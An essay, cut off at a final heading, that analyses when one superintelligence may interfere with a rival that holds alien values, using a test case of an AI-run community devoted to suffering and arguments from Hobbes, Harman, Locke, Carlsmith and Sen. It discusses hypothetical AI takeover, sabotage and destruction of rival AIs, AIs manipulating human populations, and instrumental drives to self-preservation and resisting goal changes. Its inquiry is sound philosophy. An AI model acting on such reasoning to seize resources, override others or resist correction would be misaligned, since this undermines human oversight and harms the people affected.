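# Rival superintelligences without a shared ethics: when, if ever, one may intervene against another

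## The question, a test case and the basic terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including strategy and technology. Most writing about superintelligence is about how such a system would treat human beings. A different question is when, if ever, one superintelligence may interfere with another that has different goals. States have argued over a version of this question for centuries, but they have at least some treaties, customs and moral ideas in common. Rival superintelligences might have none. They would then lack a shared ethical constraint, meaning a rule of conduct that both sides accept as binding even when they would gain by breaking it.

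### A community devoted to suffering

A hard case comes from a reader's comment on *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk Audrey Tang gave at the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2025. Tang proposed many small AIs, each tied to one place or community and federated under common rules to keep the peace between them. The commenter pointed out that such communities need not agree on values, and imagined one whose members want to maximize suffering inside their own territory. They run assembly lines for slaughter and execution. Their AI shares this aim and is persuasive enough to keep every human under its control committed to it.

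May other AIs, acting on their own values, destroy that AI and take over the community? If not, may they reach into its closed network and try to persuade its members? May they embargo the heavy elements that its AI needs, or block the sunlight from its solar panels? The commenter also asked the reverse, whether the suffering AI may do all this to neighbours whose values are closer to ours. In a milder variant, two communities quarrel almost irreconcilably over whether to allow paperclips in their respective domains. A domain is the territory, resources and activities that count as one agent's own to decide about. Nobody suffers over the paperclips, so if interference is acceptable even in this case, it is hard to see where it would not be.

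The case is hard because the suffering community attacks nobody outside its borders, so its neighbours cannot plead self-defence. Its members also approve, but because the AI whose conduct is in dispute persuaded them to, it is unclear how much their approval should count.

The commenter also did not say who is on the assembly line. The victims could be the community's own members, prisoners, animals, or digital minds that the community makes for the purpose. The important question is whether they are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake, and agents can disagree about that too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about what is good, gives the example of chickens, which cannot organise or speak up. Humans slaughter some 200 million of them a day, which looks like a moral catastrophe if chickens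 feel pain and fear. Designers could also build digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it. A poll in a domain full of such minds would show unanimous approval, though the servitude might still be bad.

### A ladder of interventions

An intervention is any act meant to change what a rival does or can do. The commenter named several. Adding open persuasion and sabotage fills the gaps and gives a rough scale from mild to drastic.

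| Intervention | What it would be in the suffering case | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | Arguing with anyone who chooses to listen | Nothing, unless the arguments work |
| Intrusive persuasion | Breaking into the closed network to argue with the members | Control over what reaches its members |
| Embargo | Refusing to supply heavy elements | Goods that belonged to someone else |
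| Blockade | Shading the solar panels, or stopping other suppliers' shipments | Resources it would have had if left alone |
| Sabotage | Disabling the slaughter lines | The use of its own equipment |
| Destruction | Eliminating the AI | The AI's existence |
| Takeover | Running the community by the intervener's values | All say over its own domain |

The order is debatable. An embargo only withholds what the intervener already owns, so one could place it below breaking into a network, but an embargo on something with no substitute can kill. The placement of persuasion is the least certain. The test case depends on one AI having talked a population into approving of slaughter, and a rival able to talk them out of it would have the same sort of power over them. At that level of skill, intrusive persuasion may amount to takeover.

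### One power or several

All of these acts require neighbours strong enough to carry them out. A multipolar world has several powers, none able to dictate to the rest. The alternative is a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code could become one, if its followers favour one another and can police it well enough that holdouts find it in their interest to join. If all superintelligences came under such a code, their world would no longer be multipolar.

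Bostrom observed that when one state in a divided world goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and better examples abroad may inspire reform. None of these remedies works against a bad singleton. If the suffering community's AI ruled everything, the question of whether a rival may shade its panels would not arise, because it would have no rivals. But a divided world is also prone to arms races and scrambles for resources, which a singleton could prevent.

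The multipolar situation may not last. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. One reply to Tang's talk predicted something similar by another route, in which AIs that begin as separate powers could bargain over their values and in effect merge. If so, the question of whether one superintelligence may intervene against another might arise only briefly, though an intervention during that time might determine which singleton follows.

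### Why very intelligent minds might still disagree

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) formulates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are independent. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If so, a mind far beyond ours would not necessarily see that cruelty is wrong. The argument depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, because a search for effective plans can serve any goal. An AI could aim to count grains of sand, or to maximize the number of paperclips, the stock example that the commenter's variant presumably borrows.

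David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support. On that view, no amount of learning would give the suffering AI a new final goal. But the thesis does not depend on Hume's view. Even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be an excellent planner.

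Bostrom conceded that a very simple system may be unable to hold very complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that strange goals are likely or that engineers could easily install a goal of their choosing. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and this version is enough for the suffering case.

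Kantians disagree, according to Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?*: some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge as they learn more. Superintelligences might, for example, discover a cosmic purpose that transforms the desires of every rational agent who understands it. (A reader's comment under that essay complains that this is poor Kant, since his categorical imperative is purely formal and points to no particular end.)

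Forethought doubts that reflection would bring even human beings with superintelligent advisers to agree. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, they may well seem alien, and people might decline to act on them or prefer not to learn them. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why people with different starting points and methods of reflection should reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, could want very different futures because they disagreed about which experiences are best. Present agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after much more reflection, because views that are close now may still be developing in different directions.

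Existing language models show some convergence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the measured preferences of different models correlate more strongly as the models get larger, and suggested that overlapping training data is the cause. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such models, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from human text. He adds that a mind without values to pick out what is relevant would have too many possibilities to consider.

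This is a serious problem for the idea of a brilliant machine given one arbitrary goal, but it is a weaker objection to the suffering case. If models agree because they learned from the same text, a community that trains its AI on something else has no reason to expect the same result. Heylighen's argument about relevance shows at most that an intelligent system needs a rich set of values, not that two such systems need the same set.

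There is also some doubt about how firm current models' values are. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared 16 models, checking whether their preferences stayed in order as the options changed gradually, and did not find that more capable models are more coherent. The best configuration in the GPT-5.4 family kept a strict order in 74.3% of comparisons, and small models such as Llama-8b did about as well as much more capable ones. Preferences this inconsistent are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would prefer.

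Another kind of convergence makes conflict more likely. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, because those means help with nearly any goal. Staying in existence is one of them, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines whether power is another. Bostrom also listed keeping one's final goals intact, which bears on the lower end of the ladder. An AI may change its plans when it learns new facts, but it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its final goals. The suffering AI itself therefore looks hard to persuade, though its human members could be easier.

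### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two superintelligences with different goals, each able to interfere with the other and neither able to make a binding promise. The standard model of their predicament is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row; Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does. With the payoffs in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, and with A's payoff first in each cell, the game between two AIs looks like this:

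| | B holds back | B intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A intervenes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by intervening. If B intervenes, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by intervening. So A does better by intervening whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both intervene and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. This result is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own move. If either AI alone stopped intervening, it would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either AI can go from 3 to 5 by intervening. Taking turns as the aggressor would average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 each, which is less than the 3 each would get from mutual restraint.

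This result does not depend on selfishness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, agents who each rationally pursue their own goals, whatever those are, may all achieve less than if they had not done so. The numbers can represent how well the world goes by each AI's own values, so an AI devoted to preventing suffering can end up with the worse outcome as easily as a greedy one.

The table seems a fair model of the paperclip dispute, where each side would presumably rather tolerate the other's policy than fight over it, but it may not fit the suffering case. If both sides hold back there, the slaughter lines keep running, and an AI that cares about suffering wherever it occurs might score that outcome at 0.5 instead of 3. It would then prefer open conflict (worth 1) to mutual restraint and would no longer face a dilemma. How low that score should be depends a good deal on how destructive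 the conflict would be, including for the victims.

### Pays, permitted, required

The numbers in such a table bear only on whether intervening serves the intervener's goals better than leaving the rival alone, once retaliation is counted. Whether intervening is permitted is a separate question about wrongdoing. Seizing a weak neighbour's paperclip factory might greatly benefit the intervener and still be wrong. Shading the suffering community's solar panels might wrong nobody, but it could be a disaster if the community's AI responds with an attack.

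Even if an AI may break into the closed network and argue with the members, it does not follow that it must. A powerful bystander does wrong by not intervening while the slaughter continues only if intervention is required. A requirement to intervene is much harder to establish than a permission, particularly when the bystander would have to sacrifice a great deal.

The commenter asked whether other AIs would have "the right to intervene", which is a question about permission. One can easily answer it by mistake with an argument about advantage, especially when the case is reversed. The suffering AI can gain from blocking its neighbours' sunlight just as they can gain from blocking its sunlight, so the two sides may have the same incentives. Whether they are also permitted to do the same things depends on what "justified" can mean between agents with no shared ethics.

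## What "justified" can mean when ethics is not shared

Suppose a neighbouring AI shades the suffering community's solar panels and claims to be justified. This claim could mean three things. The act is justified by the agent's own lights if the agent's values support it. It is justifiable to the rival if the agent can defend it to the suffering AI on grounds which that AI accepts. It is justified outright if it meets a standard that applies to both AIs, whether or not either accepts that standard.

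An AI can easily justify an intervention by its own values. A neighbour that hates suffering can justify cutting power to the slaughter lines because that stops the suffering they produce. But the suffering AI can justify blocking a neighbour's sunlight in the same way, because that makes the people there miserable, and a test that both sides pass cannot settle a dispute between them. The test does exclude some acts. Cutting the power would fail the neighbour's own test if the suffering AI's retaliation caused more suffering than the lines did, or if the blackout killed members whom the neighbour's values forbid it to harm.

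Justifying the act to the suffering AI is much harder, because the neighbour has to appeal to something that AI already accepts. Offering to remove the shades once the lines stop would give it a reason to stop, but this is a threat, and an agent can give in to a threat without thinking that anyone was entitled to make it. If the suffering AI had insisted that outsiders keep out of other domains and had then sabotaged somebody's reactor, the neighbour could hold it to its own principle, but in the original case it has done nothing like this. It also matters who the neighbour owes a justification to. The victims on the assembly line would presumably accept one readily, while the members would not, although their opinions come from the AI.

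Philosophers disagree about whether any ethical standard binds both AIs. If one does, and it condemns inflicting agony on beings who would refuse it, the neighbour may be justified outright in intervening, even though the suffering AI will never see why. The suffering AI would not be justified in intervening against the neighbour, however sincere it was. But a shared standard could also count against the neighbour, for instance by forbidding anyone to cut off a whole population's power.

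### A liberty that binds nobody

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described how people would live without a common power, an authority strong enough to keep them all in awe. They would quarrel over gain, safety and reputation, and they would be at war even when nobody was fighting. Hobbes counted a lasting readiness to fight as war, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. He thought kings were in this condition toward one another, since they watch each other with weapons drawn. Rival superintelligences with no authority above them would be in the same condition.

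Hobbes wrote that in such a condition "nothing can be unjust", because without a common power there is no law, and without law there is no injustice. There is no ownership either, because each person has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. On this view, the suffering community has only territory that nobody has yet taken, and others have no obligation to respect it.

Everyone does have the right of nature, which Hobbes defined as the liberty to use one's own power, as one judges best, to preserve one's own life. Since almost anything might help against an enemy, this amounts to a right to everything, even to other people's bodies. Hobbes distinguished a right, which is a freedom to do something or not, from a law, which obliges. The neighbour's right to shade the panels therefore doesn't oblige the AI that relies on them to leave the shades in place. It may shoot them down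 by the same right, and neither AI wrongs the other.

Hobbes's account of how people give up rights confirms this. Someone who gives up a right gives the other person nothing new, because the other person already had a right to everything. He only agrees not to hinder the other person, and until then he has no duty not to. Hobbes added that nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who is trying to kill him, since he could not hope to gain anything by doing so. So even if the suffering AI had signed a treaty that allowed for its own destruction, Hobbes would not think it obliged to submit.

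Hobbes's right of nature covers only self-preservation, so a superintelligence that was in no danger but was appalled by another's conduct could not cite it. But each agent judges what its own safety requires, and Hobbes thought this could include mastering others before they become a threat. A superintelligence could easily judge another one dangerous. Even an intervention purely to rescue others would not be unjust, since nothing is unjust in Hobbes's state of nature.

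Hobbes still saw a reason for restraint. He argued that people should seek peace where they can hope for it and, if others do the same, be content with as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves. Someone who disarms alone makes himself prey. In *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, he defined injustice as breaking a covenant, but he held that covenants of mutual trust are invalid as long as either side fears that the other will not perform. On this view, two superintelligences could sign a non-interference treaty and, with nobody to enforce it, break it without injustice.

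### Enemies who do no wrong

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman also traced morality to agreement, but he did not think it needed a government. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), he argued that morality arises when the members of a group each intend to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. The agreement need not be formal. Harman thought that asking whether it is wrong of someone to do something makes sense only in relation to such an agreement, just as asking whether a dog is large makes sense only in relation to a comparison. The same dog can be large for a chihuahua and small for a dog.

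Harman limited this claim to what he called inner judgments: that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. He wrote such a judgment as Ought(A, D, C, M), which means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and the considerations C, the best reasons support A's doing D. Someone who makes an inner judgment endorses these reasons and implies that A has them. If A has no attitudes of the relevant kind, the judgment does not apply to A.

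Harman imagined intelligent aliens who land on Earth and care nothing for human life or happiness. They have no reason to avoid an act just because it would hurt somebody. He thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would still regard them as terrible enemies and try to repel or even destroy them. He thought the same of a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, brought up to respect only the "family", who would laugh at the argument that he should not kill a bank manager.

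Harman found it odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, because the judgment seems too weak. He found it less odd to say something similar of Stalin, if we imagine that Stalin dreaded the killing but went ahead because he expected the alternative to be worse. Moral considerations could still motivate this imagined Stalin, so the size of the crime is not what makes these judgments odd.

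The suffering AI is like the beings from space. Its neighbours may call it evil, say that the slaughter ought not to be happening, and fight to end it, but they cannot say that the AI ought to have acted otherwise. They can still justify disabling a slaughter line, since that does not require blaming the AI that runs it. They cannot claim to be punishing the AI for something it had reason not to do.

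Harman's view also leaves the neighbours with some obligations. People who reject an agreement are outsiders to it, but the agreement may include rules on how to treat outsiders and enemies. If several AIs had agreed never to destroy another AI, it could be wrong for one of them to destroy even this one. The victims are not parties to any agreement, but that does not rule out concern for them. Harman observed that people object to cruelty to animals without having made an agreement with animals, because it would be arbitrary to avoid cruelty only to humans. He thought this pressure toward coherence is limited, which is why attitudes to animals are weak and wavering. An alliance of AIs might condemn the slaughter on the same grounds but do little to stop it.

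The theory may even predict such half-heartedness. Most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help, and Harman explained this as the result of tacit bargaining. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but under a demanding rule of mutual aid the rich and strong would give most of the help and get little back. Superintelligences that bargained this way might agree to leave one another alone and accept only a weak duty to rescue one another's victims. However, Loren Lomasky's *Harman's Moral Relativism* reports an objection by Christopher New: a strong, poor person has little to fear from a weak, rich one and a lot to take, so he has little reason to agree to a rule against harm. The explanation therefore seems to work only if the parties can hurt each other.

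Lomasky also denied that the inner judgments are defective. It is senseless to tell a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, because a car cannot respond to reasons. But if someone told the gangster that he ought to get on with killing the bank manager, he would understand and agree. If that sentence makes sense, so does its denial, so telling him that he ought not to do it is pointless but not senseless. Saying so to a third person who is still undecided may not even be pointless. This fits the suffering AI well, since it would follow every step of an argument against cruelty and remain unmoved, but another AI deciding whether to join an embargo might want to know whether the suffering AI was acting wrongly.

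Lomasky seems right about the language, but Harman's position also rests on the premise that an agent's reasons must come from its own goals, desires or intentions. Harman openly assumed this in 1975 and put off a full discussion of the Kantian view that reason itself can supply motives.

### Three replies

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants or agrees to. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes how he used to test his students for this view. He asked them to imagine invulnerable Martians who do not care about humans and have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming them, and then asked whether it would be wrong for the Martians to harm people. Some students said no. Others said yes, but withdrew that answer when he reminded them that the Martians had no reason to refrain. A third group said they had taken him to mean no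 reason of self-interest, and did not see how the Martians could lack a moral reason. Harman took this last answer as a strong sign that a student was not a relativist.

It is also a good answer, because if cruelty gives everyone a reason to stop, nobody can simply stipulate that the Martians have none. The suffering AI has such a reason too, even if nothing in its motivation responds to that reason. But the realist then has to explain what kind of reason could fail to move an agent however well that agent thought. One could say instead that an act can be wrong even if the agent has no reason to avoid it, but then it is less clear why the agent should care that it is wrong.

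Even if the suffering AI is doing wrong, a further argument is needed to show that a neighbour may stop it. John Locke gave one in *Of the State of Nature*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that people without a government are still bound by a law of nature, which anyone can learn by reasoning. It forbids harming another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. Locke argued that this law would be useless if nobody could enforce it. Since people without a government are equals, whatever one of them may do to enforce it, all may do, including those who were not harmed.

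Locke expected readers to find this strange, and he asked them how else a state could punish a foreigner. The foreigner is not subject to the state's laws, so the state must be using a power that any person has over any other. He also thought the rulers of independent states are in a state of nature with one another, even when they have treaties. Unlike Hobbes, he thought promises bind there, because "keeping of faith belongs to men as men". On his view, a non-interference treaty could bind two superintelligences with no enforcer above them.

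Locke held that punishment must be proportionate and may serve only reparation and restraint, with reparation due only to whoever suffered the injury. A neighbour that has lost nothing could therefore disable the slaughter lines, but it could not keep the community's heavy elements as compensation. Locke did allow anyone to destroy a murderer "as a lion or a tiger", because he thought a murderer has declared war on all mankind.

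It is less clear whether Locke's law covers the suffering case. He based it on the equality of human beings, all made by one God and all God's property, and he thought that lower creatures exist for human use. A digital mind on an assembly line might not qualify for protection, and a superintelligence is hardly the equal of its human neighbours. Lomasky sketches a Lockean view without the theology, in which rights limit interference because each individual has its own life to lead. That view would extend more easily to digital minds. But it also restricts helping people against their will, so a rescuer would have to find out whether the victims want rescuing, and would owe something to those who do not.

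An error theorist agrees with the realist that moral claims are meant to hold for everyone, but thinks that nothing makes them true. John Mackie of Oxford held such a view. The New York Review of Books, reviewing books by Mackie and Harman, discussed one argument for it, that objective values would explain nothing. To an error theorist, it is false that the neighbour is justified outright in shading the panels, and also false that shading them would be wrong. This doesn't mean that everything is permitted, since that would be another moral claim. The neighbour can still act on its values. The reviewer allowed that ordinary moral judgment might carry on unchanged, though many people would feel the loss of objective values as deeply as a loss of belief in God.

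Harman suggested that relativists can still treat ordinary moral judgments as true when they are correct relative to the framework the speaker has in mind. He compared them to judgments about motion. People who believe in absolute motion still say true things about what is moving, because they respond to motion relative to some background, whether they realise it or not. But on this view, the suffering AI's judgments could be as true relative to its framework as its neighbours' are relative to theirs.

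### The symmetry argument

The commenter's reversed case suggests an argument against anyone who justifies an intervention by their own values alone. Let A be the neighbour and B the suffering AI.

1. A may intervene against B, because A's values condemn what B does.
2. B's values condemn what A does.
3. No standpoint that both accept ranks A's values above B's.
4. Like cases call for like judgments.
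5. So B may intervene against A.

The second premise may be false, because in the original case B wants to maximize suffering inside its own territory and may not care what happens elsewhere. The argument only works if B has ambitions beyond its territory.

A more serious weakness is that the third premise states only that A and B share no ranking. This doesn't make the two cases alike, because they could differ in a way that B refuses to recognise. Someone who thinks A must justify its act to B will treat such a difference as irrelevant, so for them the argument succeeds, but a realist will reject it.

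B might also reject the principle that like cases should be treated alike. But A is the one claiming a permission, and it can hardly cite a reason for itself and deny the same reason to B without saying how they differ. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman 1978) considers a related objection to Harman's own view. If a moral demand applies to one person and not another, something must explain why, and the explanation looks like a more basic principle that covers both. Harman thought relativism survives this objection. It is still a difficulty for A, because any principle A uses to distinguish itself from B will also apply to A, and A may not satisfy it.

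There are several ways to respond, and they give different verdicts.

| Response | A stops the slaughter | B attacks A to spread suffering | Either side attacks over paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit both | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Forbid both | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Favour the true values | Depends on what is true | Depends on what is true | Depends on what is true |
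| Look at what the values demand | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Favour the side that tolerates the other | Forbidden, unless the victims count as others | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Hobbes permits both sides to fight. His position is consistent, because A can accept that B does no wrong by attacking and still fight back. But if everyone is always permitted to fight, the permission doesn't help anyone decide whether to do so, and invading a neighbour to make paperclips is as permissible as rescuing victims.

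Forbidding both sides from intervening seems right in the paperclip case. In the suffering case, it gives B everything it wants and the victims nothing. It also requires a rule of non-interference that binds both sides, and agents with no shared ethics have no more reason to recognise that rule than any other, unless they reach it by bargaining. A ban that also covered open persuasion would be far too strong.

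A could say that its values are true and B's are not. If A is right, its case does differ from B's. But B can say the same, and a rule that permits intervention by whoever has the true values will in practice permit it by anyone confident of having them. The truth might not favour A either. The essay from Oxford University Press raises the possibility that superintelligences will discover correct values by which human beings do not matter. An A built to protect humans would then hold false values, and its own argument would count against it.

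A could also judge values by what they require, regardless of whose they are. It might propose that anyone may intervene to stop agony inflicted on beings who would refuse it. This rule treats both sides alike, because it would allow B to intervene if A ran slaughter lines. It favours A only because A runs none. I would not expect B to accept the rule, because B sees nothing wrong with the agony, so it cannot justify the intervention to B. A must either give the rule a realist defence or admit that it is acting on its own values, though on a principle it would also apply to itself.

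Toleration is the response B is most likely to accept. It protects whichever side leaves the other alone, much like Hobbes's advice to be content with as much liberty as one allows others. If B attacks its neighbours, it loses this protection. But in the original case B attacks nobody outside its borders, so A would be the intolerant one if it intervened. A rule of toleration therefore protects the slaughter lines, which a rule against cruelty would allow A to shut down. One could try to reconcile the two rules by counting the victims among those B must leave alone, but B would dispute that.

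### Being sure and being wrong

Intervention is harder to justify if A may be mistaken about its values. Suppose A and B are each 95% sure of their values, which are incompatible. At most one of them is right, so a rule that lets any agent intervene if it is 95% sure will permit at least one mistaken agent to do so. If A has no better grounds for its confidence than B has, it should not think itself more likely to be right than B, so its confidence should be at most 50%. A may believe that its grounds are better, for example because B's makers trained B on a narrow selection of texts, but B probably believes something similar about A.

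The possibility of error counts most heavily against irreversible acts. In an invented example, destroying B might be worth 10 if A's values are right and −100 if they are wrong. At 90% confidence the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and A would need to be about 91% sure for it to reach zero. An embargo that A can lift later might be worth 6 if A is right and −20 if it is wrong, for an expected value of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4 at the same confidence. This calculation assumes that A can measure the harm from a moral mistake on the same scale as the good it hopes to do, and it is not obvious how A could.

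An agent can be wrong even if there are no moral truths. Harman described a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, although other parts of the society's moral agreement imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that the slaves are less than human hides the contradiction. Without the myth, the owners would be wrong by their own standards. The suffering AI's neighbours could have similar myths about it, or about themselves.

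Some of the relevant errors concern facts that matter to both sides. If the victims are digital minds, for example, both sides need to know whether they feel anything. The neighbour needs to know before it starts a war over them, and the AI that aims to create suffering needs to know because, if they feel nothing, its assembly lines are failing by its own standards. This is one of the few questions on which the two might cooperate.

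Locke admitted that people are bad judges in their own cases, since they favour themselves and their friends and punish others too harshly. His remedy was government, which rival superintelligences do not have. Without a government, he thought, someone who judges wrongly answers to the rest of mankind, but that helps little if nobody else is strong enough to hold a superintelligence to account. Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligence should give weight to norms held more widely than its own. A rule about borders might also reduce the damage from mistaken confidence, because it is usually easier to tell whether one AI has entered another's territory than whether its values are true. The rule would work only if the two sides agreed on what belongs to each.

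## What lies within a rival's own domain

A rule about borders protects an AI from neighbours who wrongly believe they know better. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), argued for leaving others alone even when one has no doubts about one's own values. (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer.)

Carlsmith was responding to a picture of AI risk, associated mainly with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which each powerful agent tries to fill the universe with whatever it likes most. Humans and paperclip maximizers can then seem to differ only in taste. A strict utilitarian fits this picture uncomfortably well, since the atoms in a human body could presumably produce more pleasure in some other arrangement. But most people would not kill a population of aliens just because they could and had a better use for the atoms. They would treat the aliens' wish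 to live as a reason in itself not to kill them. Carlsmith called this niceness, and he thought it also includes respect and help that takes little effort. Niceness gives some weight to what others want, but he rejected the view that one should simply satisfy everyone's combined preferences, partly because some people are sadists.

### The people who like paperclips

Carlsmith imagined a liberal society much like ours, except that a sect devoted to paperclips appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulous about the law, and they spend their spare money on making paperclips. They keep boxes of them in their back yards, and the richer members own warehouses. By ordinary liberal standards, it is hard to say what is wrong with this, since liberals also let people spend their evenings on noise music, stamps or bad television.

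Someone who wanted to stop the sect would have what Carlsmith calls a meddling preference, a preference about what another agent does inside its own domain. Wanting nobody to make paperclips is a meddling preference, but wanting nobody to steal them is not, because theft concerns the border between domains. Theories that rank whole worlds from better to worse usually produce meddling preferences, because a world includes every agent's domain. A superintelligence that wanted as much happiness or beauty as possible would have such preferences about nearly everything its rivals did.

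Carlsmith also separated two fears about AI. One is that AIs will kill people, take their property and overthrow their governments. Such aggression justifies unusually strong defence, including killing where necessary and proportionate. The other is that AIs with strange values will gain power and steer the future toward something worthless, which they could do without attacking anyone.

To examine the second fear alone, Carlsmith imagines that the sect prospers. Its members are smarter, more productive and better coordinated than other people, and every trade they make is honest and benefits both sides. They will soon have more power than all other groups combined. He stipulates that they will go on respecting everyone's rights and that everyone else will have domains that are very large by today's standards, but most of the resources of the future will become paperclips.

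Carlsmith thought that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", but very different from a massacre, because the distant galaxies do not belong to humanity in any meaningful sense and the sect takes nothing from anyone by getting there first. He compared the dispute to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, rather than to one country invading the other. People who prefer joy to paperclips may compete for the galaxies but may not attack the sect to get them. On the ladder of interventions, this would presumably allow open persuasion and a refusal to trade, but exclude sabotage, destruction and takeover.

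One of his reasons is that the more differences in values an agent accepts as grounds for violence, the more it invites either constant violence or a world where everyone has the same values. The most likely result is violence to make everyone's values the same.

Carlsmith applied this to a thought experiment that Yudkowsky had given the podcast host Lex Fridman, in which Fridman wakes up inside a computer run by very slow aliens. In Yudkowsky's version the aliens practise something like factory farming, and Carlsmith agreed that cruelty can justify crossing a border. But if the aliens were peaceful paperclip makers who did not suffer and enjoyed very little, he thought Fridman should mostly leave them alone. Fridman could escape to another planet, but he should not take over the aliens' government and convert their factories.

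This justification rests on the intervener's own values. Carlsmith did not claim that the liberal ethic is neutral or that other agents would converge on it, and he expected liberals to need force against those who reject it. The justification therefore gives a reason to hold back to a liberal superintelligence, but not to a rival that cares only about paperclips.

It is also unclear how much waste would justify violating a rival's border. Suppose a minor theft would put most of the galaxies to far better use and still leave every member of the sect comfortable. An agent that regards the waste as a catastrophe may find it hard to accept that it must not steal. Carlsmith's distinction shows that theft and competition need different justifications, but not that theft can never be justified. He admitted that a future could satisfy minimal liberal norms and still be horrifying, with no love,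 joy or even consciousness. His answer was that agents who care about these things need enough power to preserve them.

Wei Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, gave a reason to keep as many resources as possible. After millions of years of study, superintelligent philosophers might discover which moral theory is right but control only a small fraction of the universe because their ancestors gave the rest away. It would be safer to keep the resources and hand them over later if that turns out to be right. Carlsmith replied that, by the same argument, a small team of AI programmers should take everything for themselves and share it with humanity only if they later decided they should. Wei Dai thought the cases differ because people would not trust such a team and small groups have a poor record in moral philosophy.

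If superintelligence A claims every galaxy until it has worked out what is right, its rival B has no more reason to accept this than the rest of humanity has to accept such a claim from the programmers. B could also make the same claim for the same reason.

### Sen's theorem

Carlsmith wants agents to give weight to others' preferences and to respect what is theirs. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even very weak versions of these two demands can conflict.

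Suppose there are two new AIs, A and B, and a paperclip factory. Either A runs the factory (a), B runs it (b), or nobody does (c). A thinks paperclips are pointless and would like nobody to make any, but it would rather run the factory itself than see B become more attached to making them. B enjoys making paperclips and would enjoy it even more if A made them.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
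|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | c: nobody runs it | a: A runs it | b: B runs it |
| **B** | a: A runs it | b: B runs it | c: nobody runs it |

Options a and c differ only in what A does in its own domain. If A has the final say there, c must rank above a. Options b and c differ only in what B does, so b must rank above c. Both AIs prefer a to b, so a should rank above b. These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option one picks, another ranks above it.

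The example has the same structure as Sen's own, in which a prude would prefer that nobody read a certain book but would rather read it himself than let another man read it. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Geist 2009), a set of slides on the theorem, lists conditions that no rule for combining people's preferences can satisfy together. The rule must identify a best option in every finite set of options, whatever preferences people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank that option higher (the weak Pareto principle). And at least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of options.

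The two domains share option c in the factory case, but a cycle can arise even when they have no option in common. Suppose A has the final say between x and y, and B between z and w. A prefers them in the order w, x, y, z, and B in the order y, z, w, x. A therefore puts x above y, and B puts z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, so x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x.

The conflict comes from meddling preferences, which are preferences about the other AI's conduct. If each AI cared only about its own conduct, A would dislike a and be indifferent between b and c, while B would like b best and be indifferent between the other two. Option b would then rank first without any conflict. But superintelligences with goals for the whole universe would have meddling preferences all the time. A third AI that tried to arbitrate between them would sometimes be unable to both respect their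 domains and give them whatever they both wanted.

### Ways around the theorem

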